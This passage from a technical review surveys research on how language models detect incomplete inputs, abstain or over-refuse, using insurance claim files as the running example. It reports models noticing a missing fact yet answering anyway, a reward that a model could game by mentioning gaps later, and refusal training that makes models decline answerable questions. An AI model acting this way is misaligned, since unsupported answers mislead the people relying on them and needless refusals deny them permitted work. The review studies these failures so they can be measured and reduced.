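An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the three missing facts can't change the result. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and nobody has recorded their age or whether they have had a stroke. Their total could be from 1 to 4, so the result is still unknown even though their file contains more facts than the first patient's.

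Each test showed a model one sufficient case and one insufficient case from the same scoring system and asked which was sufficient. The two cases in each of the 120 original pairs lacked the same number of facts. Watanabe and colleagues then made new versions by adding a relevant fact or irrelevant text to one of the cases, always in such a way that the right answer stayed the same. This gave 1,080 pairs in all. They measured the pull of the added text as

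attraction = error rate when the text is added to the insufficient case − error rate when it is added to the sufficient case

A positive value means the addition made a case look more complete. The table gives error rates in per cent and attraction in percentage points. The irrelevant text here was as long as the added fact.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, no addition | Errors, fact added to insufficient case | Attraction, relevant fact | Attraction, irrelevant text |
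|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2 | 52.5 | +29.2 | −20.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7 | 5.0 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5 | 52.5 | +16.7 | −16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5 | 23.3 | +19.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2 | 49.2 | +26.7 | −35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0 | 24.2 | +19.2 | −10.0 |

With reasoning off, a single extra fact made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.5 do slightly worse than random guessing. Irrelevant text had the opposite effect, making a case look less complete, so input length can't explain the bias. Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of irrelevant text, but most of the effect of relevant facts remained in Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting, the remaining effect was small enough that it could be due to chance.

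Reasoning made these models much better at judging whether they had enough information, but it made the models in AbstentionBench worse at abstaining. The newer models may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Watanabe and colleagues asked the model which of two cases had enough information, which implied that one of them did. The prompts in AbstentionBench didn't raise the issue, so the model had to do so unprompted. A model may therefore be able to judge whether a file is complete but fail to do so when an insurer asks only for a decision.

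The medical cases were also unusually simple. They averaged 41 tokens and came with an explicit rule, while a claim file can run to many pages and seldom has a points total. The bias could be larger or smaller in claim files. It is most worrying when several documents in a long file describe the damage but none records when it began, because each relevant document may make the model more likely to decide.

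Models that notice a gap tend to underestimate its size. Huang and colleagues measure the size as k, the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the answer in every case. In their guessing example, k is three because telling four swimming animals apart requires knowing whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. On logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated k about four times as often as they overestimated it. They answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, but when they had to ask for the facts themselves, they often stopped too early. If a claim lacks both the date of the leak and the start date of the policy, such a model might ask for the plumber's report and then decide the claim without asking when the policy started.

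## Methods for detecting incomplete inputs

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models can identify a missing fact and still answer the question. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave incomplete questions to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A judge model checked whether the reasoning identified the gap and, separately, whether the final reply abstained.

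The table gives their results in per cent. "Noticed" and "abstained" refer to incomplete questions, and "correct" to complete ones.

| Method | DeepSeek: noticed | Abstained | Correct | Qwen3: noticed | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Instruction to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
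| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the models for abstaining on incomplete questions and for answering complete ones correctly. It helped, but both models still answered some questions after detecting that information was missing. DeepSeek's detection rate exceeded its abstention rate by 12 percentage points. For Qwen3, the difference is probably about 6 points, but the paper reports two detection rates. Its text gives 77.8% for detection and 63.6% for abstention, a difference of about 14 points, while its results table gives 69.4% for detection, which fits the paper's other calculations.

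If an insurer's software has access to the model's reasoning text, it can escalate a file whenever the reasoning mentions a gap, even if the model doesn't abstain. With the unchanged DeepSeek model, this would have caught 45% of incomplete questions, compared with 19% when relying on abstention. It might also have flagged some complete questions, but this comparison doesn't measure that.

### Judge-Then-Solve

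Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve to make a model abstain when it detects that its input is incomplete. Before solving a problem, the model lists the facts it has, checks whether they determine the answer, and writes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

The model first learns this format from 1,091 example replies. Reinforcement learning then samples eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is

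R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length

- Format: 1 if the reply follows the required structure, otherwise 0.
- Consistency: 1 if the final reply does what the verdict implies, otherwise 0.
- Task: 1 for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question. This term applies only if the reply earns the format and consistency points.
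- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1, and only for failures. It favours shorter replies when the model answered an incomplete question, and longer ones when it failed to answer a complete question correctly.

One of the paper's examples is a word problem that omits the number of slices in a pizza. Jenny gives a third of the pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. How many slices are left? If the pizza started with n slices, the answer is 5n/12 − 2, which is 3 for a 12-slice pizza and 8 for a 24-slice one.

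A model trained with Judge-Then-Solve lists the two fractions and the two slices, finds nothing that converts fractions into slices, writes "UNANSWERABLE" and adds that the total is missing. That reply scores 3. If the model wrote "ANSWERABLE" and guessed 3 slices, it would score about 2, because its verdict and reply would agree. It would score lowest, about 1, if it wrote "UNANSWERABLE" and then guessed 3 slices, because the guess would contradict the verdict.

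After this training, both models abstained on nearly every question where they noticed a gap, and their replies to incomplete questions shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But Qwen3 still missed 27% of the gaps, and a simple instruction had already produced most of its improvement.

The method also makes models abstain on some complete questions. DeepSeek answered all of them before training but declined 7.6% afterward. At these rates, in 1,000 files of which 100 were incomplete, the trained model would flag about 70 more incomplete files for review, but also about 68 complete ones that didn't need it. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the rates could differ in another run.

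### Asking what is missing and checking the answer

An insurer can also ask a model directly whether a file is complete, but the reply may change from one attempt to the next. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that conflicting judgements became much more common when they asked twice instead of once, and levelled off after four attempts. Their method, Identify-then-Verify, uses five attempts:

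1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question and the source text five times and states what is missing each time.
2. A program converts the statements into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when meanings are similar. It selects the statement with the highest average similarity to the others.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checks whether the source text really lacks that information. If it finds the information, the system labels the text sufficient. Otherwise it labels the text insufficient.

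Suppose four of the five statements about the pizza say in different words that the total number of slices is missing, while the fifth says Bill's appetite is unknown. If the four have similarities of 0.9 with one another and 0.3 with the fifth, each of the four averages (3 × 0.9 + 0.3)/4 = 0.75. The fifth averages 0.3, so the program selects one of the four. GPT-4o then checks the problem for the number of slices and doesn't find it, so the system labels the problem insufficient.

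The last step also catches cases where the small model wrongly flags information as missing. If the problem did say that the pizza had 12 slices, the model might still list Mark's number of slices as missing. A lenient check would reject this because the number can be calculated: a quarter of 12 is 3. A strict check that looked for the number in the text would accept it and wrongly label the problem insufficient.

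The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with that of two simpler methods, asking GPT-4o for a verdict and asking a model to answer or reply "unanswerable". A dash means Jain and Garimella report no score.

| Question set | Direct verdict | Answer or "unanswerable" | Identify-then-Verify, lenient | Identify-then-Verify, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 | – |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | – |
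| BBC news | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 | 90.2 |

The lenient version helped most on questions that require several steps or some inference. It did badly on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval, where the expected labels often require an explicit answer in the text. In one example, the question was when a chief executive would resign, and the answer in the text was "next year". GPT-4o accepted this, but the benchmark required a date.

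The strict version's score on FaithEval doesn't show whether it can tell complete inputs from incomplete ones, because the test used only questions whose passages lacked the answer. A system that called every passage insufficient would have scored 100%. An insurer should also test a strict version on complete files, where it would raise any false alarms.

Identify-then-Verify needs six model calls per question, five of them to a small model. It also produces a description of the missing information that an adjuster can put in a letter to the claimant. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method meant to produce a similar output: a yes-or-no verdict and a list of separate missing facts.

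None of these methods checks whether the information supplied is true. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model said it couldn't determine a total because no price was given. When the question added an invented price of $3 each, the model calculated $42 without comment. The question began "Given that", so treating the price as an assumption was reasonable. But on questions about a passage, models sometimes attributed the invented fact to the passage. Similarly, a claimant's covering letter saying the leak began in March might satisfy a completeness check that should have required the plumber's report.

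### Watching the reasoning for signs of a gap

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that the models they tested needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. A program monitoring the text as the model writes can therefore stop the model and escalate the file to a human reviewer.

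Models also express doubt on complete problems, so a single mention of missing information does not reliably show that an input is incomplete. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether such phrases appear unusually often. They compared reasoning about complete and incomplete school problems and extracted 102 expressions that suggest missing information, such as "impossible to determine". To set the threshold, a company then needs only examples of its own model's reasoning on complete problems.

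Their renewal rule uses the gaps between these expressions. Let μ be the average gap, in tokens, when the model reasons about complete problems, and σ the standard deviation of the gaps. If N expressions have appeared by token t, the rule calculates

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Z is the number of expressions above the expected count, divided by the typical variation. If μ and σ are both 250, the expected count by token 1,000 is 4 and the typical variation is 2, so ten expressions would give Z = 3. The rule checks Z every 250 tokens and uses a higher threshold to allow for the repeated checks. With four checks and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 2.2, so the program would stop the model at Z = 3.

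The Maxwise rule uses density, the number of expressions per token. For each complete example, it records the highest density at any check. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these maximums. If new complete problems resemble the examples, the chance of stopping on a new one is at most 5%.

The table gives averages over 12 reasoning models. Each cell shows the percentage of complete problems on which the rule stopped the model, followed by the percentage for incomplete problems.

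| Problem set | Stop after a fixed length | Renewal rule | Maxwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5 / 32.2 | 3.8 / 69.8 | 5.4 / 70.9 |
| UMWP | 0.6 / 8.6 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 5.5 / 48.7 |
| MiP | 20.7 / 61.5 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 3.2 / 73.4 |
| MMLU mathematics | 12.9 / 39.9 | 0.8 / 66.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |

The thresholds came from GSM8K, a set of school problems, but false alarms stayed near or below the 5% target on the other sets. Long reasoning alone was a much worse signal, because some complete problems also need long solutions. The keyword rules caught fewer incomplete problems in UMWP, partly because models often finished those problems before the first check at 250 tokens. On incomplete problems, the rules saved 38% to 70% of tokens on average.

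Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled reasoning from the test sets themselves to estimate how many more gaps could be detected from the text. At comparable false-alarm rates, the keyword rules caught about 82–85% as many gaps as these classifiers. Better phrase lists might therefore help somewhat, but they cannot detect a gap that the model never mentions.

These results also apply mainly to mathematics. Insurance claims have their own vocabulary, and a model might write "the file does not show" about a file that is complete but unfavourable. An insurer would need to set the threshold on its own complete claims and then test it on files after deliberately removing something from them.

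### Classifiers that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity, which can contain signs of a missing fact that don't appear in its output. Xie and colleagues tested an existing probe for unanswerable questions, using GSM8K to set its threshold. With Qwen3-14B on the MiP problems, the probe flagged 94.2% of incomplete problems and 40.4% of complete ones. The renewal rule flagged 80.8% of incomplete problems and 3.9% of complete ones.

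At those rates, in 1,000 files, 100 of them incomplete, the probe would catch 94 of the incomplete files and raise 363 false alarms, while the renewal rule would catch 81 and raise 35. MiP is a small set, but the probe had similar trouble on MMLU mathematics. It worked much better on problems like those used to set its threshold. Xie and colleagues suggest that it had picked up other features of the text along with the missing information.

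Nguyen and colleagues tried to isolate the parts of a model that affect the choice between answering and abstaining. Their margin, introduced earlier, compares the model's preference for opening with an answer and for opening with an abstention. The margin is approximately a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x)

Here vₖ(x) is the contribution of component k, and κ(x) collects the remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

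The paper's method gave each model component a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The dials were trained to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to turn every dial up and then with pressure to turn every dial down. Dials that stayed up despite the downward pressure marked components that promote answering, and those that stayed down despite the upward pressure marked components that promote abstention. The paper calls these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of the components across ten models.

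The components that promote answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated needless abstentions, but making the abstention components a thousand times stronger still left many unsupported answers. This may explain why some models detect missing information but answer anyway, although it concerns activity before the reply starts, whereas Gu and colleagues studied the models' written reasoning.

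Adding the contributions loses information. One question might produce +5 and −3, and another +2 and 0, but both sums are 2. Nguyen and colleagues so trained a small classifier on the separate contributions. It averaged 81.4% accuracy, about 12 points higher than the sign of the margin achieved, and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components was only about 69% accurate, so the selection of components mattered.

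The classifier also improved accuracy on two question sets it hadn't seen. But the researchers didn't test whether a fixed threshold would keep false alarms down when the questions changed, which the older probe had failed to do. One of their three training sets contains questions with no definite answer, so the classifier detects more than incomplete inputs.

A related problem is that a model can receive a photograph and still answer as if it had seen only the question. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) created labels for this problem by running each question with and without its image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model without the image said it couldn't answer.

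They then tested whether simple probes could predict these labels from the models' internal activity while the image was present. To make it harder for a probe to rely on the topic, they rephrased questions to get pairs with the same image and nearly the same wording but different labels. Probes that read the main stream of activity running through the layers were 57–75% accurate on these pairs across two models and three question sets, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that read the difference in activity with and without the image reached 71–97%. A classifier that read only the text of the replies scored 45–67%.

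The more accurate probes are of limited use to an insurer because they require running the model without the image, and an insurer that has done so can compare the two replies directly. The labels are also approximate, because a model might process a photograph of a damp ceiling and still give the same answer it would have given from the claim form alone.

### Changing the input and watching the answer

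Comparing replies with and without an input doesn't require access to the model's internals. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define the idea precisely. Let p(· | Q, V) be the probabilities of all possible answers to question Q with image V, and let V′ be another image that could accompany the same question. Then

grounding: G = average of KL(p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′))

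The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, p, differs from another, p′. It is Σ p · log(p/p′), which is 0 when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives "before the policy" a probability of 0.8 when its input includes the claimant's photograph. If the probability stays at 0.8 when that photograph is replaced with one from another claim, the divergence is 0. If it falls to 0.3, the divergence is about 0.53.

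If G is zero, the model's answers don't depend on which image it receives. An unchanged answer on a single file is weaker evidence of this, since two different photographs can support the same conclusion. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the right photograph correctly. The insurer can estimate the probabilities by sampling several replies, but a small sample can miss small changes.

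The comparison is most useful across many files. If removing the photographs from 200 old claims changes hardly any decisions, the insurer has reason to suspect that the model mostly ignores photographs.

For text, *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the evidence instead of removing it. The method changes the names of people, organisations and places, among other details, to invented ones throughout the question and documents. It then asks the question again and converts the new answer back to the original names and details. A model that takes its answer from the documents should give the corresponding invented name, while one that relies on memory may not. The method makes three altered copies and keeps the original answer if the converted answers' average agreement with it is at least 0.60, which in the simplest version means at least two matches out of three.

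With GPT-5.1, Twin Worlds abstained on 70.1% of FaithEval questions, where the evidence was missing or misleading. The model abstained on 5.1% of them when asked directly. On HotpotQA, Twin Worlds abstained on only 0.3% of questions and answered 93.9% correctly. RC-RAG, which manipulates the context to estimate the risk of an unsupported answer, abstained on 48.6% of FaithEval questions and 27.2% of HotpotQA questions.

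Twin Worlds needs three model calls in addition to the original. An insurer would also have to adapt it for dates, because replacing each date independently could move the leak to the other side of the policy's start date and change the correct answer. Shifting every date in the file by the same number of days would preserve their order.

### Training on missing images and rewarding shorter reasoning

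Ahmed and colleagues argue that models describe missing images partly because standard training barely penalises it. With A as the answer and H as entropy, the extra training loss of the best model that ignores the image is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The image's contribution is how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the text leaves two answers equally likely and the image shows which is correct, the reduction is 0.69 nats. If the text already makes one of the two answers 90% likely, the reduction is only 0.33 nats. Standard training sets contain no examples with a blank or mismatched image.

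TIDE first trains the connection between the image and language parts of a model to match questions with the right images. It then pairs each question with four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. It trains the model to answer when shown the correct image and to abstain for the other three.

Across ten models, some trained more than once, TIDE reduced how often a model treated blank or wrong images as valid evidence, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The rate of needless abstention varied widely between training runs. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs of the same Qwen model and reached 44.3% in one InternVL run.

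Ahmed and colleagues also tested which training examples mattered, using only the second stage on the Qwen model. The table gives percentages, and its middle columns show how often the model treated each kind of bad image as valid evidence.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
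| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Training only on complete examples made the model much worse at recognising bad images. An insurer that adapts a model using only well-documented past claims could cause the same problem. Adding blank images to the training data solved the problem for blank images, but the model still treated almost every wrong photograph as valid. Mismatches within one domain, such as a kitchen photograph from someone else's claim, remained the hardest to detect.

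An insurer that controls the model can adjust the balance between needless abstentions and accepted bad images after training. In one run, lowering the score of the first token of an abstention cut needless abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the model then treated 10.3% of bad images as valid. These rates are probably too high, since the automated judge counted more invented evidence than human annotators did.

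For missing facts in text, Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for stopping soon after it finds a gap. If a reply's reasoning has n sentences and first identifies missing information in sentence k, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

A correct abstention scores 0.625 if the reasoning identifies the gap in sentence 10 but continues to sentence 40, and about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that training mostly shortened the reasoning instead.

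The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The abstract reports an average gain of 14.7% in abstention performance, while the results section reports 17.5 percentage points. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Penalizing length alone shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by about 9 points, so the benefit of stopping early depended on where the model stopped.

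Besides abstaining, a model can usefully respond to an incomplete question by asking for the missing fact or giving a conditional answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to favour these two replies over a generic refusal. For the pizza problem, a conditional answer would be 5n/12 − 2. For a claim, it could be "covered if the leak began on or after 1 March", so the adjuster would know to check when the leak began.

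Training a model to detect incomplete inputs requires incomplete examples. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) makes them by deleting a random sentence that contains a number and using a language model to check whether the problem is still solvable. If the model classifies the problem as unsolvable, the method labels the deleted sentence essential. An insurer could do the same with old claims, but people should check a sample, because a model that misses gaps will label some incomplete files as complete.

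### What each method needs

The table shows what a company needs when it uses each method on a new case.

| Method | What it reads | Access to the model | Extra work per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks | Files and request | None | Negligible |
| Instruction to check first | Reply | Ordinary use | Slightly longer request |
| Identify-then-Verify | Replies | Ordinary use | Six model calls |
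| Removing or replacing an input | Replies | Ordinary use | One or more extra calls |
| Twin Worlds | Replies | Ordinary use | Three extra calls and name replacement |
| Renewal and Maxwise rules | Reasoning text | Visible reasoning | Counting phrases |
| Judge-Then-Solve or reward for early stopping | Reply | Ability to train the model | Usually less text than before |
| TIDE | Reply | Ability to train the model | None after training |
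| Commit-Abstain classifier | Internal activity | Model's internals | Small classifier |
| Mirage Probes | Internal activity | Model's internals | Small classifier, plus a run without the image for the most accurate version |

Ordinary software should look for missing files before any model reads the case. It can compare the attachments listed on the claim form with those that arrived, confirm that each file opens, and look for blank images, unfilled placeholders and gaps in page numbering. It should also count the files actually sent and give the model that number, instead of using fixed text in a template. Software can detect that page two of the plumber's report is missing, but a model or a person still needs to check whether a complete report includes when the leak began.

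## How refusal training changes what a refusal means

Post-training can leave a model with a habit of hedging, and reasoning training can make it abstain less often. Training can also make a model abstain on an insurance claim file that is complete and easy to decide, because examples taught it to say "I don't know" or safety training taught it to avoid the subject. Sometimes a separate filter stops the request before the model reads the file. An adjuster may see nearly the same sentence in all these cases.

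### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Before training a model to express uncertainty, a developer has to find out which questions it can't answer correctly. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested a model once on every question in a training set. They added "I am sure" to the examples it had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest, then trained the model on all the examples. Every example kept its correct answer, so this method teaches the model to hedge. Another version teaches the model to refuse by replacing the answers in the "unsure" examples with expressions of uncertainty.

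Refusal training usually made the model's confidence a better guide to its errors. Zhang and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is high when the answers the model is most confident in are mostly right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 after refusal training and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, on subjects included in the training. The benefit didn't always extend to new subjects. On unfamiliar parts of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 after refusal training and 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

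Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". Half the examples get that label no matter how much the model knows, so the share of hedged replies depends partly on where the developer sets the cut-off.

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied training a model to say "I don't know" in place of its wrong answers. They report that accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.05% to 28.57% because the model began refusing questions it could have answered. They attribute the drop to two conflicts in the training data.

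They call one of them static conflict. Suppose a model knows what one of a manufacturer's damage codes means, but not the next code on the list. The two questions produce almost the same internal activity, yet the training examples tell the model to answer one and refuse the other. It may learn to refuse both. Zhu and colleagues measure the problem with

conflict rate = "I don't know" questions with a near-identical answered question / all "I don't know" questions

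Two questions count as near-identical if the cosine similarity of the model's internal activity on them is above a threshold, such as 0.97. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

The other problem, dynamic conflict, arises because a model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it again. Of the MMLU questions on which it had given the right option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. The original labels would still have taught the model to refuse these questions. On TriviaQA, only 12–23% of such questions improved. The 69% probably overstates how many questions the model had learned to answer, because even a small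 rise in probability counted on MMLU, whereas on TriviaQA the model had to get more of its ten attempts right than before.

The CRaFT method discards the wrongly answered questions that improved in this trial run. From the rest, it picks the ones the model was least certain about and labels them "I don't know". It keeps the original answers only for questions that the model got right and was most certain about. This removes many near-identical pairs, but it also leaves out questions on which the model was confidently wrong. The model therefore gets little training on the errors that a reviewer would most like to catch.

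The table shows results for Llama 3 8B in per cent. The training data had four "I don't know" examples for every answered one.

| Questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 67 |
| MMLU | Labels from correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 75 |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 85 |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 67 |
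| TriviaQA | Labels from correctness only | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 77 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 80 |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 40 |
| Natural Questions | Labels from correctness only | 17.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 | 40 |
| Natural Questions | CRaFT | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 41 |

Although CRaFT targets over-refusal, it cost the model 13.5 points of correct answers on MMLU, compared with 2.9 for the simpler method. It did better on the paper's main score because it removed far more wrong answers. That score simplifies to

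score = correct − wrong × (correct before training / wrong before training)

A model that refuses at random scores zero, because its refusals remove the same proportion of right and wrong answers. Of the two hypothetical models compared earlier, Model A would score 66 − 14 × 70/30, or about 33, and Model B would score 56 − 24 × 70/30, or 0.

Both methods scored about zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions not used in training. The model refused more than half the questions, but the answers it still gave were correct only about as often as before. An insurer would have paid people to review those refusals without lowering the error rate among the remaining answers. Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of this, since only 30% of the model's answers to these questions were correct after ordinary fine-tuning. The refusals may therefore have been better chosen than the score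 suggests.

Refusals can also depend on one sentence in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. This is a single, briefly described experiment, but it suggests that an engineer who shortens a prompt could stop a model from abstaining without changing the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had described refusal as a skill that carries over to new tasks, but they always asked the model in their tests whether it was sure, so they didn't show that it would express doubt unprompted.

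The reward that Wang and colleagues used for short questions also favored guessing whenever the chance of being right was above 10%, since a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Even so, models learned to refuse faster than they learned to answer correctly. In one training run, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply during the first 40 steps, while right answers increased mostly after that. On SimpleQA, training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.6% to 13.0% and its right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. Most of the new refusals were appropriate, since the model had known few of the answers. But the model didn't know much less after training, so refusals rose mainly because it had become more willing to refuse.

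### Safety refusals and knowledge refusals inside a model

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and some insurance files resemble those requests. For example, a fire investigator's report might describe how someone used petrol to start a fire. A model may decline to assess that claim even when it has all the information it needs.

If safety refusals and knowledge refusals came from separate processes, an engineer might be able to tell them apart from the model's internal activity. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four questions. Each set has a question that calls for a knowledge refusal, one that calls for a safety refusal, and a control for each, changed as little as possible, that the model should answer. One template asks how to find the phone number for a named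 target. The target is fictional or otherwise unsupported in the knowledge version, and real but sensitive in the safety version.

The researchers kept a set of questions only if all six of their models refused both refusal questions and answered both controls. Three of the models were ordinary assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were versions the researchers had trained to refuse, first with CRaFT for questions they lacked the knowledge to answer and then with another method for safety. When the researchers trained for safety first, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The order of training stages can therefore change how often a model answers, even when the training data are the same.

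Son and colleagues computed one direction at each layer for each kind of refusal by subtracting the average activity on the controls from the average on the refusal questions. Ji and colleagues also subtracted averages to compute a direction for hedging.

At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79 across the six models. At a cosine of 0.75, two directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.94 along the line midway between them and 0.35 at right angles to it. Most of each direction is therefore common to both kinds of refusal, but a smaller part is specific to one.

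They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish refusal questions from controls. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy across the six models, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

A classifier trained only on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals about as well as safety ones, but one trained on knowledge refusals did little better than guessing on safety refusals. An insurer that used the first classifier to remove safety refusals from a review queue would also remove many files that the model refused for lack of knowledge.

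Knowledge refusals and safety refusals became clearly distinct only in the last layers. In one model, the activity there favoured words such as "based" and "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. The part common to both favoured words such as "sorry". Son and colleagues conclude that a shared process produces the refusal and that later layers supply the reason for it.

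Itai and colleagues found much less overlap when they used their matched pairs of questions to compute directions for missing knowledge, safety and ambiguity in Qwen3-4B. The cosine was 0.19 between knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are small but above chance, since two random directions in this model usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The three directions came from different layers, between 17 and 20, which may have lowered the cosines.

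Itai and colleagues also measured how clearly each cause shows up in the model's internal activity, by comparing the gap between the two groups of questions with the spread within each group. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for safety and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but did not rise notably in the middle layers for ambiguous questions. In this small model, at least, internal activity would be more useful for recognising sensitive requests than ambiguous ones.

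### Recognising an impossible question without refusing it

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540° or the result of a line of Python that can only raise an error. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in each model's internal activity separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. But models could still reply to impossible questions with answers such as "0" or "True".

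Du and Hu first removed the variation found among answerable questions, such as topic and format. The cosine between this recognition direction and the direction for safety refusals then averaged 0.087, so the two were nearly at right angles. Without that step, the average was 0.24, and about 81% of its size came from the variation they had removed.

They also computed a direction from behaviour, by comparing impossible questions where the model's reply acknowledged the problem with those it simply answered. In the six main cases, this direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. They couldn't compute one for outright refusals, because the models refused essentially none of the 50 impossible questions in each test.

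The separation between recognition and safety refusal largely predates post-training. Du and Hu compared six models before and after instruction tuning, and the cosine between the two directions differed by only 0.04 on average. The recognition direction already worked well before tuning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Son and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things.

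| Study | Questions compared | Did the model have to refuse? | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
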